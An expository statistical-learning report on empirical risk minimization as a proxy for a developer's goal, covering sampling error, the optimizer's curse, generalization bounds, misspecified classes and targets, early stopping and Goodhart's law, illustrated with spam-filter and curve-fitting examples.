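# Empirical risk minimization as proxy optimization: sampling error, misspecified models and misspecified targets

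## Training loss, population risk and the goal

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the principle behind most supervised machine learning. A developer collects examples with known answers, measures each candidate predictor's average error on them, and keeps the candidate with the lowest average. Because the answers to these examples are already known, low error on them is useful only as a proxy for low error on future cases. Developers usually want low error on future cases because they expect it to bring about something else, such as a usable inbox or better care for the sickest patients, so the average error on the examples is a proxy for that goal too.

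Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) traces the field back to Russia in the 1960s. Statistical learning theory studies how much the average loss on the training examples can differ from the average loss on future cases. It offers much less guidance on how far either average can be from measuring what the developer wanted.

### Loss, sample and risk

Suppose an email provider wants to filter spam. Each email is an input x, and its label y is either "spam" or "wanted". Staff label n = 1,000 old emails, and the resulting pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) form the sample. A predictor f is any rule that assigns a label to an email. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the predicted label against y. The simplest choice, zero-one loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The hypothesis class F is the set of rules the learning method can choose from, such as all rules that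 add up points for suspicious words and label an email "spam" if the total exceeds some threshold.

The empirical risk, or training loss, is the average loss on the sample:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The population risk is the expected loss of the same predictor over P, the probability distribution that produces emails and their labels:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

ERM selects the f in F with the smallest Rₙ(f). Selecting the f with the smallest R(f) would be better, but computing R requires knowing P.

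The theory needs no assumption about the shape of P, but the examples must be independent draws from P, and P must stay the same afterwards. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a case where independence fails, because chemists pick by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. P also covers the labelling. Staff sometimes mark a wanted email as spam by mistake, and such errors count as ordinary noise in the theory. But if the staff consistently mark a charity's newsletter as spam, the filter with the lowest possible population risk blocks the newsletter, because R measures only agreement with the labels.

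Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a filter can tell only three kinds of email apart:

- Ordinary emails make up 60% of the mail, and none of them are spam.
- Doubtful emails make up 20%, and 70% of them are spam.
- Blatant emails make up 20%, and all of them are spam.

Under zero-one loss, the best possible filter with the same information blocks the doubtful and blatant emails. It wrongly blocks the 30% of doubtful emails that people wanted, so its population risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the sample of 1,000 happens to contain 200 doubtful emails, of which 150 are spam instead of the expected 140, the same filter has a training loss of 0.05, slightly below its population risk.

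### Two substitutions

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several mechanisms, and at least one of them, selecting results that score well by chance, can occur even when the measure doesn't conflict with its purpose.

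In the blog post *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) connected the law to overfitting, where training loss keeps falling after performance on new data has stopped improving. In his example, he wants to show that an image classifier works well, as measured by its accuracy on a standard test dataset, but he trains it using "a proxy objective on a proxy dataset". He may not train on the test images, so he uses other images. He also cannot train for accuracy directly, because accuracy jumps from wrong to right and gives gradient methods no slope to follow. He instead minimizes cross-entropy, a smooth loss that depends on how much probability the classifier gives to the correct answer.

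These are separate substitutions, and a developer can undo either one without touching the other. With unlimited training images, the proxy dataset would match the population and the classifier would still be minimizing cross-entropy. With a slow search method that can handle accuracy directly, the objective would be right and the sample would still be finite. (There is arguably a further proxy in the example, since accuracy on one test dataset stands in for "works well".)

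How much harm does the dataset substitution do? Sohl-Dickstein argues for what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization of the proxy makes the goal worse, beyond merely ceasing to help, and he considers this extremely general. His own toy experiment is more mixed. He fitted models of three sizes to the same ten data points:

- With 4 parameters, the model missed some points but stayed smooth.
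- With 10 parameters, it hit every point and swung wildly away from them.
- With 10,000 parameters, it also hit every point, and passed smoothly between them.

The two larger models both fit the training data perfectly but would perform very differently on new inputs. So the damage depends on the model as well as on how far the developer lowers training loss.

The objective substitution in his example is among the mildest. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a theorem on when a convex loss can replace zero-one loss: the loss must be differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. Logistic loss meets this condition, so any sequence of predictors that drives its population risk to the minimum also drives the error rate to the minimum. However, the minimum here is over essentially all functions, as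 *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) points out about the classical results. Within a restricted hypothesis class, the predictor with the lowest logistic loss need not have the lowest error rate.

No comparable theorem connects a spam filter's error rate to what people want from their email, because stating one would require writing down what they want.

Goodhart himself has studied another mechanism. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider the case where the training data are clean but people who face the finished model change their inputs to get a better prediction, as spammers do when they learn which words a filter blocks. Standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, does not detect the resulting bias, because the manipulation starts after training. This manipulation changes P itself, so the analysis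 below, which holds P fixed, does not cover it.

### The accounting identity

Suppose that the email provider could write its goal as a loss. Deleting a spam message by hand costs a user one unit of annoyance, and losing a wanted email costs five. Let G(f) be the expected cost per email under filter f. The provider's shortfall is G(f) − min G, the distance between the filter it has and the best filter it could have had. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

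G(f) − min G = [R(f) − min R] + [G(f) − R(f)] + [min R − min G]

where both minima run over all possible predictors. This is pure arithmetic and holds for any G and R. R(f) − min R is the excess risk, the quantity that learning theory studies. G(f) − R(f) is the cost that the training objective fails to register for this particular filter, and min R − min G compares the best achievable values of the two losses. If the loss and labels express the goal exactly, then G and R are the same function and both of these terms vanish. They exist only because of target misspecification, meaning that the loss or the labels define something other than the goal.

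The spam example has three filters worth comparing:

| Filter | R(f) | G(f) | R(f) − min R | G(f) − R(f) | min R − min G | G(f) − min G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Block blatant emails | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Block blatant and doubtful emails | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

Population risk falls with each step down the table. Harm to users falls from 0.34 to 0.14, then rises to 0.30 because the last filter discards wanted emails, each of which counts as five units of harm. None of the figures include sampling error, so a provider with infinitely many labelled emails would end up with the filter in the bottom row.

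The middle row has positive excess risk and no shortfall. A provider could reach this result by chance. If its sample held only five doubtful emails, there would be a 16% chance that two or fewer were spam, and ERM would then select delivery for doubtful mail. This counts as a failure in learning theory, even though users would be better off.

G and R must be on the same scale to be compared. In the table, both are in units of one misdelivered spam message. If R were a logistic loss and G a count of lost emails, G(f) − R(f) would subtract quantities with different units. For some pairs of losses, the excess risk under one bounds the excess risk under the other. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves that, for logistic loss, excess zero-one risk is at most the square root of 2M times the excess logistic risk, where M is a constant of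 the problem. With M = 1, an excess logistic risk of 0.02 guarantees only that the excess error rate is at most 0.2. To guarantee 0.02, the excess logistic risk has to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0002.

A bound on excess risk therefore limits only one term of the identity. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, such a bound "does not translate" to the developer's goal, and that a model near-optimal on its training objective could in principle have an arbitrarily large shortfall. This is correct when we know only R. If we also know that G and R never differ by more than ε on any predictor, the two misspecification terms add up to at most 2ε, and the shortfall is at most the excess risk plus 2ε.

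Learning theory applies the same argument to the gap between Rₙ and R. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds excess risk with a term equal to twice the largest such gap over the hypothesis class. Because the sample comes from P, this gap shrinks as the sample grows, provided that the class is not too rich. Generalization bounds are derived from this fact. More labelled emails do not shrink the gap between R and G. To learn its size, somebody has to measure the goal itself, for example by asking users which lost emails they minded.

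### Inside excess risk, and two meanings of "misspecification"

The usual breakdown of excess risk comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007). Approximation error is the excess risk of the best predictor in the hypothesis class. Estimation error comes from choosing a predictor on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Optimization error is the change in population risk when the training algorithm stops before it has fully minimized training loss.

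Definitions of optimization error vary. Jiao and colleagues measure it as a gap in training loss, which can never be negative. Maier and colleagues measure it as a gap in population risk, as Bottou and Bousquet do. This second gap can be negative, contrary to what Maier and colleagues state, because an algorithm that stops early sometimes finds a predictor that does better on new data than the exact minimizer of training loss.

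"Misspecification" causes more confusion because people use it for two unrelated problems. To a statistician it usually means class misspecification, where the hypothesis class or statistical model does not contain the truth about the quantity it predicts. In AI safety it usually means that the objective is wrong. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for data scientists on avoiding discrimination, first uses the word in the statistician's sense, for a linear model of a quadratic relationship, and then applies it to an imperfect proxy target and a wrong loss function. Maier and colleagues mostly mean the objective, but they also describe estimation error as "a second source of misspecification", which extends the term to sampling noise. Some writers similarly stretch "approximation error" to cover the distance between a loss and a goal. In this report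 it refers only to the limits of the hypothesis class.

Target misspecification also goes by other names. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls a family of problems with labels "target variable bias". *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes two cases. In the first, labels measure the wrong kind of thing, such as the cost of care instead of the severity of illness. The second is subtler, because the label is the right kind of thing. A hospital may record how severe each patient's illness actually is when its doctors need to know how severe it would be under different circumstances. Better labels cannot fully solve this second problem.

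Class misspecification is sometimes harmless. A model that estimates a 60% chance that doubtful emails are spam, when the true chance is 70%, still blocks the same emails as a correct model would. When misspecification does cause harm, the standard remedy is a richer hypothesis class, but this can backfire if the target is misspecified. Suppose the provider's software could express only the first two filters in the table. With plenty of data, ERM would pick the one that blocks blatant emails. That filter has an approximation error of 0.08 but gives users the best possible result. Adding the third filter would remove the approximation error but more than double the harm to users, from 0.14 to 0.30.

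## Choosing the best of a thousand classifiers on one sample

Suppose the email provider tests 1,000 spam filters. A separate coin flip fixed each filter's answer to each possible email before anyone looked at a label. Each filter misclassifies 50% of new emails, so its population risk is 0.5. The provider scores all 1,000 on the same 100 labelled emails and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, as ERM prescribes.

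The filters get an average of about 50 of the 100 emails wrong, with a standard deviation of 5. About 28 of the 1,000 get 40 or fewer wrong, and the best one gets about 34 wrong on average. The provider installs this filter, which then gets about half of the new mail wrong.

The training loss of each filter is its population risk plus noise from the luck of the sample:

Rₙ(f) = R(f) + noise

For any single filter the noise averages out to zero over repeated samples. But the provider keeps the filter with the lowest sum, and since R(f) is the same for all of them, that means keeping the filter with the luckiest noise. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean on average, and 3.24 × 5 is roughly 16 points. The size of the illusion depends on the number of filters and the number of emails:

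| Filters tested | Best training error, 100 emails | Best training error, 10,000 emails | Error on new emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 33.9% | 48.4% | 50% |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006. In one of their examples, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero, with noise of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 (*Optimizer's curse*).

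The mistake is to judge the winner as if it had been the only candidate. A filter picked before the test has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of making 34 or fewer mistakes, so that result would be impressive. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 filters does so is 59%. *Overfitting Explained* (1997) attributes overfitting in general to this error: most modelling algorithms pick the best of several components, test it against a distribution that is correct only for a single component, and so add components that don't belong in the model.

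### Training loss is too low on average, and the winner is no better than the best

The guessers are an extreme case, but the direction of the error is the same for any hypothesis class. Let f̂ be the winner, and let f* be the predictor in F with the lowest population risk. Then

E[Rₙ(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)]

where the expectations average over possible samples. (R(f*) is the minimum over F only, whereas min R in the accounting identity ran over all predictors.)

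The left half holds because the winner has the lowest training loss in F, so Rₙ(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f*) in every sample. Averaging over samples preserves this inequality, and the right side averages to R(f*) because f* does not depend on the sample. The right half holds because no member of F, including whichever one wins, has a lower population risk than f*.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages.

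For the guessers the three quantities are 34%, 50% and 50%. The right half is an equality because there was no better filter to miss. The five doubtful emails from the previous section show both halves at work. Each is spam with probability 70%, and the provider blocks or delivers all doubtful mail according to the majority. Counting errors on doubtful mail only:

- the winning rule has an average training error of 25.4%
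- the best rule, blocking, has a population risk of 30%
- the winning rule has an average population risk of 36.5%, because 16% of the time the majority points the wrong way.

On average, the provider does 11.1 points worse than it expects. The left half of the ordering accounts for 4.6 of those points, and the right half for the other 6.5, which come from sometimes picking the worse rule.

These are averages, and a single sample can err in the other direction. If exactly three of the five emails are spam, which happens 31% of the time, the provider correctly blocks doubtful mail but sees a training error of 40%, above the true 30%. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) states a version of the ordering for probabilities, in which training loss is at least as likely to understate the chosen classifier's population risk as the best achievable risk.

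*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports that the gap between the average minimum training loss and the true minimum falls steadily as the sample grows. In many numerical experiments, however, the gap shrank slowly and could still matter at large sample sizes.

### A bound that covers every filter at once

The ordering gives no magnitude. For a single filter, Hoeffding's inequality does. Take a filter f that somebody chose before drawing the sample, and a loss between 0 and 1. The losses on n independent examples are then independent draws with mean R(f), and

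P(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to an allowed failure probability d and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/d)/(2n)). With d = 0.05 and n = 100, ε is 13.6 percentage points.

This guarantee does not apply to the winner. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the choice of winner depends on the whole sample, so the winner's losses on the individual examples are no longer independent. With the guessers, the winner's training error is more than 13.6 points below 50% in about 96% of samples, although the guarantee should fail in at most 5%.

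The standard repair is to demand that every filter in F has a training loss close to its population risk, all in the same sample. If so, the winner does too, whichever filter it is. The union bound makes this affordable: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With k filters in F,

P(some f in F has |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

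and setting this equal to d gives

ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n))

This is the finite-class generalization bound. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the same proof and states the result as a sample size, n ≥ ln(2k/d)/(2ε²). For 1,000 filters and d = 0.05, ε is 23 percentage points at n = 100 and 2.3 at n = 10,000.

For the guessers the bound is only slightly loose. In about 97% of samples, all 1,000 training errors lie within 20 points of 50%.

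The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so a million filters at n = 100 would raise ε from 23 points to just under 30. Course notes from the University of Washington cite this as a reason for optimism about getting accurate estimates for very large finite classes without huge amounts of data. Sutherland is less optimistic about the classes people actually use. A 100-megabyte neural network is one of 2 to the power of 800 million possible files, and even the logarithm of that number is enormous. The bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with only 50% confidence, that ERM comes within 20 points of the best such network.

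Much of the union bound's size comes from ignoring how similar the candidates are. It counts two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter separately, although they make almost the same mistakes. The same overcounting occurs even for a filter with one adjustable threshold. Its class is infinite in theory, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a computer storing the threshold in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ versions. At n = 10,000, the bound is then 4.9 points, and with ten such parameters it is 15 points.

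### Why the winner's guarantee is twice as wide

The bound limits how far the winner's score can be from its own population risk. A developer may also want to know how much worse the winner is than f*. If every filter's training loss is within ε of its population risk, then

R(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + ε ≤ Rₙ(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because the winner has the lowest training loss. The factor of two is there because the sample can understate the winner's true error and overstate the best filter's at the same time. Suppose ε is 5 points. A filter with a true error of 40% might score 45% on the sample, and so might one with a true error of 50%. ERM could then pick the second filter, which is 10 points worse than the best.

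For 1,000 filters, this guarantee is 46 points at n = 100, which is close to useless, and 4.6 points at n = 10,000. Sutherland tightens it slightly by noting that f* is the only filter for which we need to rule out a sample error far above the true error. This reduces the number of events to rule out from 2k to k + 1 and lowers the guarantee at n = 100 from 46 points to 44.5.

A provider that mainly wants an honest score for its winner has a cheaper option, which is to test it on 100 fresh emails. The winner no longer depends on the sample that scores it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the margin returns to 13.6 points. (Statisticians also have formulas that correct training loss without fresh data, such as Mallows' Cp.)

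### What the proof assumes

The argument needs four conditions, and each of them can fail in ordinary practice.

- The examples are independent draws. Suppose the 100 emails are really ten messages with ten copies each. A filter gives identical emails the same answer, so each guesser gets only ten coin flips, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 makes no mistakes at all. The formula with n = 100 would put a training error below 27% almost out of reach.
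- New emails come from the same distribution P, which stops being true once spammers change their wording.
- Training loss and population risk average the same loss, and that loss has a limited range. If losing a wanted email costs five units instead of one, the loss runs from 0 to 5 and the 23 points become 1.15 units. Squared error may have no upper limit at all.
- Somebody fixed the hypothesis class before seeing the sample. A lookup table that stores the 100 labelled emails and flips a coin for everything else has a training loss of 0 and a population risk of about 50%. It was not among the 1,000, and the bound does not cover it.

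The last condition is easy to break without noticing. If a developer looks at the results, thinks of a new filter and tries it on the same emails, then k must include every filter the developer might have tried had the results been different. Shared test sets raise the same problem for a whole field. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' worry that researchers gradually overfit to benchmarks, so that test scores misrepresent what models can do.

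None of the four conditions depends on what the provider wants. The proof works for any rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of filter and email. If staff labelled emails by whether they contain an even number of letters, the bound for 1,000 filters and 100 emails would still be 23 points.

The bound on sampling error can even imply that a bad outcome is likely. For the three filters in the previous section's table (k = 3) and n = 10,000, it puts the selected filter's population risk within about 3 points of the lowest, with at least 95% probability. The two lowest population risks differ by 8 points, so with at least 95% probability ERM selects the filter that blocks doubtful mail, although users would be better off with either of the others.

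### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort proxy failures into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between the two, and adversarial Goodhart happens when other agents exploit the proxy for their own purposes.

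The 1,000 guessers are an almost perfect example of regressional Goodhart, if population risk is treated as the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's equation is the same as the one at the start of this section, with different letters. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) equates regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse and notes that an unbiased estimate becomes biased once someone selects the option with the highest estimate.

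This sounds fairly harmless, since a noisy score still beats no score. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that options above a high proxy threshold should be better on average than the rest. But overfitting often makes a predictor worse, and sampling noise alone can do that too. Suppose the provider starts with one real filter that errs on 40% of emails, then adds the 1,000 guessers to the pool. On 100 emails, some guesser beats the real filter about 86% of the time, and the winner's average population risk rises from 40% to nearly 49%. Given that pool, picking the lowest training loss is still slightly better than picking at random. The harm came from enlarging the pool. With 10,000 emails it disappears, because the best guesser scores about 48% and the real filter about 40%. (The noise in this example is well behaved. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's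 law*, give a case where heavy-tailed proxy error makes over-optimization harmful.)

In principle, Bayesian reasoning removes the disappointment. A provider that knew all its filters were guessing would estimate the winner's error at 50%, whatever its score. Shrinkage methods apply a milder version of this correction. Demski and Garrabrant single out learning theory as a field where Bayesian reasoning is hard to apply, because the calculation is often infeasible and the prior may not match the world.

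Garrabrant has also classed many overfitting failures as extremal. This classification fits the lookup table. Among ordinary filters, a lower training loss is decent evidence of a lower population risk, but a filter with zero training loss may well work differently, by memorizing the answers. The classification does not fit the guessers, since the one with 34 mistakes works exactly like the one with 50. Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional–extremal distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, which would make a curve that swings wildly between its training points a regressional failure.

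Manheim and Garrabrant's machine-learning example of extremal Goodhart is a case of underfitting. Someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are too small to notice in the observed range, then uses it to select cases far outside that range, where those terms dominate. So the extremal label can apply to models that are too simple as well as to models that are too flexible. It depends on whether the selected cases lie outside what the data covered. If they also lie outside P, the generalization bound no longer applies.

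*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* rejects the regressional category. It argues that Goodhart's law is about measures that stop being good, whereas an imperfectly correlated proxy is as good after selection as it was before. This is correct for ranking the guessers, because training loss never carried information about which one was better. But it is wrong for estimating how well a filter works, because training loss is an unbiased estimate for each filter before selection and is 16 points too low for the winner afterwards.

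Some of the disagreement is about the word "overfitting". *What is overfitting* (2021) distinguishes two senses of the word, a gap between training and test performance and a model that is more complex than it should be. The guessers overfit only in the first sense, since the winner is no more complex than the filters it beat. Even in that sense, overfitting is narrower than Goodhart's law, which also covers spammers gaming the filter.

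## A straight line fitted to a curve

The finite-class bound gives only an upper limit on estimation error and leaves out approximation error. In a small regression where we know the truth, we can calculate both errors, along with the optimization error from stopping training early.

Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y be x² plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 (variance 0.09) at every x. An analyst who doesn't know this formula collects n pairs (x, y) and fits a predictor by least squares, which is ERM with squared error as the loss. She is considering two hypothesis classes, lines (a + bx), which have two coefficients, and quadratics (a + bx + cx²), which have three. The true function, x², is a quadratic but not a line, so using lines is class misspecification.

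The noise is unpredictable, so every predictor f has a population risk of 0.09 plus E[(f(x) − x²)²]. The second term is its excess risk.

### The best possible line

Write u = x − 1/2, so that x² = u² + u + 1/4. A line can reproduce u + 1/4 exactly. The difficulty is u², which has the same value at u and at −u and is therefore uncorrelated with u over the interval. A line can do no better than replace it with its mean, 1/12. The best line is u + 1/4 + 1/12, or

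f*(x) = x − 1/6

The part it misses is u² − 1/12, and the average square of that is

E[u⁴] − (1/12)² = 1/80 − 1/144 = 1/180

So the approximation error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, and more data will not reduce it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two kinds of consistency. Fitting lines here is consistent with respect to the class of lines, because with enough data the risk approaches that of x − 1/6. But it is not Bayes-consistent, which would require the risk to approach the lowest that any predictor can reach.

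The error is small because x² bends little between 0 and 1. The best line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle, and both gaps are well within one standard deviation of the noise. (Over a different range of inputs, the best line would be a different line.)

### With ten points, the wrong class predicts better

To leading order, each coefficient adds σ²/n to the estimation error, where σ² is the noise variance. To see why, rewrite a class with d coefficients as a weighted sum of d functions that are uncorrelated over the inputs and have a mean square of one. Least squares then estimates each weight roughly as an average over n noisy examples, with variance σ²/n. Because the functions are uncorrelated, the squared errors simply add up:

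estimation error ≈ dσ²/n

| n | Line: approximation + estimation | Line: total | Quadratic: estimation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0056 + 0.0180 | 0.0236 | 0.0270 |
| 16 | 0.0056 + 0.0113 | 0.0168 | 0.0169 |
| 100 | 0.0056 + 0.0018 | 0.0074 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.0056 + 0.0002 | 0.0057 | 0.0003 |

With ten points, the line predicts better on average than a fit from the class that contains the truth. Adding the third coefficient would remove 0.0056 of approximation error but add 0.009 of estimation error. The line predicts better while σ²/n exceeds 1/180, so up to n = 180σ², or about 16 points. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the crossover would be at 180 points.

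The line's advantage at n = 10 is modest. Including the unpredictable noise, the two population risks are about 0.114 and 0.117.

Training loss gives the opposite ranking. Every line is a quadratic with c = 0, so the best quadratic never has a higher training loss than the best line on the same sample. At n = 10, the expected training loss is 0.063 for the quadratic and about 0.076 for the line. An analyst who chose between the classes by training loss would always choose the quadratic.

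### Where the formula is rough

The approximation dσ²/n is too low for small samples. Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that noise alone raises the average error of least squares by at least σ²d/(n − d + 1), whatever the distribution of the inputs. At n = 10 that is 0.020 for the line and 0.034 for the quadratic. The approximation would be right if the ten inputs were always spread out just like the population, but they sometimes bunch together and leave the curvature almost undetermined, and these bad fits raise the average. For Gaussian inputs the exact figure is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which would be 0.045 for three coefficients, but this is only a rough guide here because x and x² are not Gaussian.

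The line's estimation error needs a further correction because its misfit behaves like extra noise. The misfit is largest at the ends of the interval, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. Mourtada's leading term for misspecified models adds 1/(70n) to the estimation error in this example, or 0.0014 at n = 10.

With both corrections, the excess risk at n = 10 is about 0.027 for the line and 0.034 for the quadratic, and both figures are still somewhat too low. So the line's advantage is larger than in the table, and the crossover moves from n = 16 to n = 18 or somewhat higher. At n = 100 the corrections hardly matter.

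### Stopping gradient descent early

So far the analyst has solved each least-squares problem exactly, which makes the optimization error zero. Suppose she instead fits the quadratic by gradient descent. She starts from a = b = c = 0 and repeatedly moves the coefficients a short distance in the direction that lowers training loss fastest.

Some combinations of coefficients settle much sooner than others. The slowest is roughly 0.13 − 0.71x + 0.69x², a shallow dip that stays close to zero over the whole interval. Adding or removing some of it barely changes the training loss, so gradient descent takes thousands of steps to find the right amount.

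Suppose that gradient descent has covered a fraction s of the distance from zero to the least-squares value for one such combination. To leading order, that combination contributes

(1 − s)²A + s²σ²/n

to the excess risk, where A is the cost of leaving it out entirely. The first term falls as training goes on and the second rises. For the shallow dip, A is 0.0013, while σ²/n at n = 10 is 0.009. Fitting it completely adds about seven times as much error as it removes.

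With a step size of 0.5, adding up the three combinations gives the following excess risks. The optimization error is the difference from the exact least-squares fit.

| Steps | Excess risk, n = 10 | Optimization error, n = 10 | Excess risk, n = 100 | Optimization error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0455 | +0.0185 | 0.0375 | +0.0348 |
| 10 | 0.0268 | −0.0002 | 0.0169 | +0.0142 |
| 30 | 0.0179 | −0.0091 | 0.0039 | +0.0012 |
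| 100 | 0.0191 | −0.0079 | 0.0028 | +0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0230 | −0.0040 | 0.0024 | −0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0270 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0 |

With ten training points, training loss keeps falling after step 30 while excess risk rises by half. The model class and the target are both correct, so the rise is due entirely to sampling noise.

### Why the optimization error can be negative

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, follow Bottou and Bousquet in measuring optimization error by population risk. The population risk of the exact empirical minimizer exceeds that of f*, the best predictor in the class, by the estimation error. An optimizer that starts from zero can pass closer to f* before it reaches the minimizer. The optimization error can therefore cancel some of the estimation error, but never more than all of it, since no predictor in the class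 has a lower population risk than f*.

Early stopping can also help beyond this example. The expression above has slope 2σ²/n at s = 1, which is positive whenever there is noise, so stopping very slightly short of the minimum helps on average. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) prove in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* that early stopping helps for generic data and a wide range of step-size schedules. They also identify exceptions, such as when the loss already includes a large enough penalty on the size of the coefficients.

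Early stopping can improve on least squares even though Mourtada proves least squares exactly minimax optimal for well-specified linear models, because minimax optimality concerns the worst case over all possible true coefficients. Stopping early after starting from zero favors small coefficients, which helps in this example because the true ones are small. If the truth had been 5x² with the same noise, stopping at step 30 with ten points would have given an excess risk of 0.074 instead of 0.027. The right stopping time depends on the unknown truth, so an analyst has to estimate it, typically by watching the loss on held-out data, though with ten points she can hold out only a few.

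Early stopping also reverses the ranking of the two classes. The quadratic stopped at step 30 has an excess risk of 0.018, compared with 0.024 for the exactly fitted line. The line gains less from early stopping, which lowers its excess risk only to about 0.022. So the line's advantage at n = 10 was over a fully trained quadratic. A richer class does better than the line when there is a suitable limit on how closely it fits the sample.

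Early stopping is thus an old form of regularization. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) traces it to neural-network training in 1989 and to applied mathematics in 1974. A common alternative is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The same paper shows that the risk of an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopped at the best time, is at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) find in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, when the linear model is well specified, the excess risk of early-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's. For some problems, ridge regression is worse by a factor that grows with the sample size, even with the best penalty.

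### When data run out and when time runs out

The analyst has three choices to make: the size of the class, the number of examples to use, and how accurately to minimize training loss. Bottou and Bousquet treat these as one optimization problem with two limits, the number of available examples and the available computing time. The effects run as follows:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Computing time |
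|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | falls | rises | varies | rises |
| More examples | unaffected | falls | varies | rises |
| Looser minimization | unaffected | unaffected | rises | falls |

The best combination depends on whether examples or computing time runs out first. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if examples run out first. The analyst should then use every example, and she can minimize as accurately as she likes because she has enough computing time. She still has to choose the size of the class by weighing approximation error against estimation error, as in the choice between the line and the quadratic.

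In a large-scale problem, computing time runs out before the training examples do. Minimizing the training loss accurately uses time that could have gone to more examples. Because training loss only approximates population risk, minimizing it exactly is often a waste.

The quadratic shows the trade-off if we set an artificial limit on computation. The limit is artificial because solving for three coefficients exactly takes almost no time. Suppose the analyst has plenty of data but can make only 3,000 example visits. Each step of gradient descent visits every example in use once.

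| Examples used | Steps | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.0196 |
| 75 | 40 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.0039 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.0162 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0367 |

Training on only ten examples wastes the budget on fitting their noise, while training on a thousand leaves too few steps to fit the curve. The best of these options uses 75 examples and stops well before the minimum.

This trade-off is so sharp because each step has to use every example. Stochastic gradient descent instead updates the coefficients after a single randomly chosen example. It is a poor optimizer, because it needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ to bring training loss within a tolerance ρ of its minimum, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs a number proportional to log(1/ρ). But each step takes little computation, and Bottou and Bousquet's bound on the number of steps does not depend on the number of examples.

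The comparison reverses when the aim is low population risk. In the least favourable case that Bottou and Bousquet consider, where estimation error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size, the time needed to reach an excess error ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε² for ordinary gradient descent and as 1/ε for stochastic gradient descent. They conclude that stochastic algorithms generalize best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

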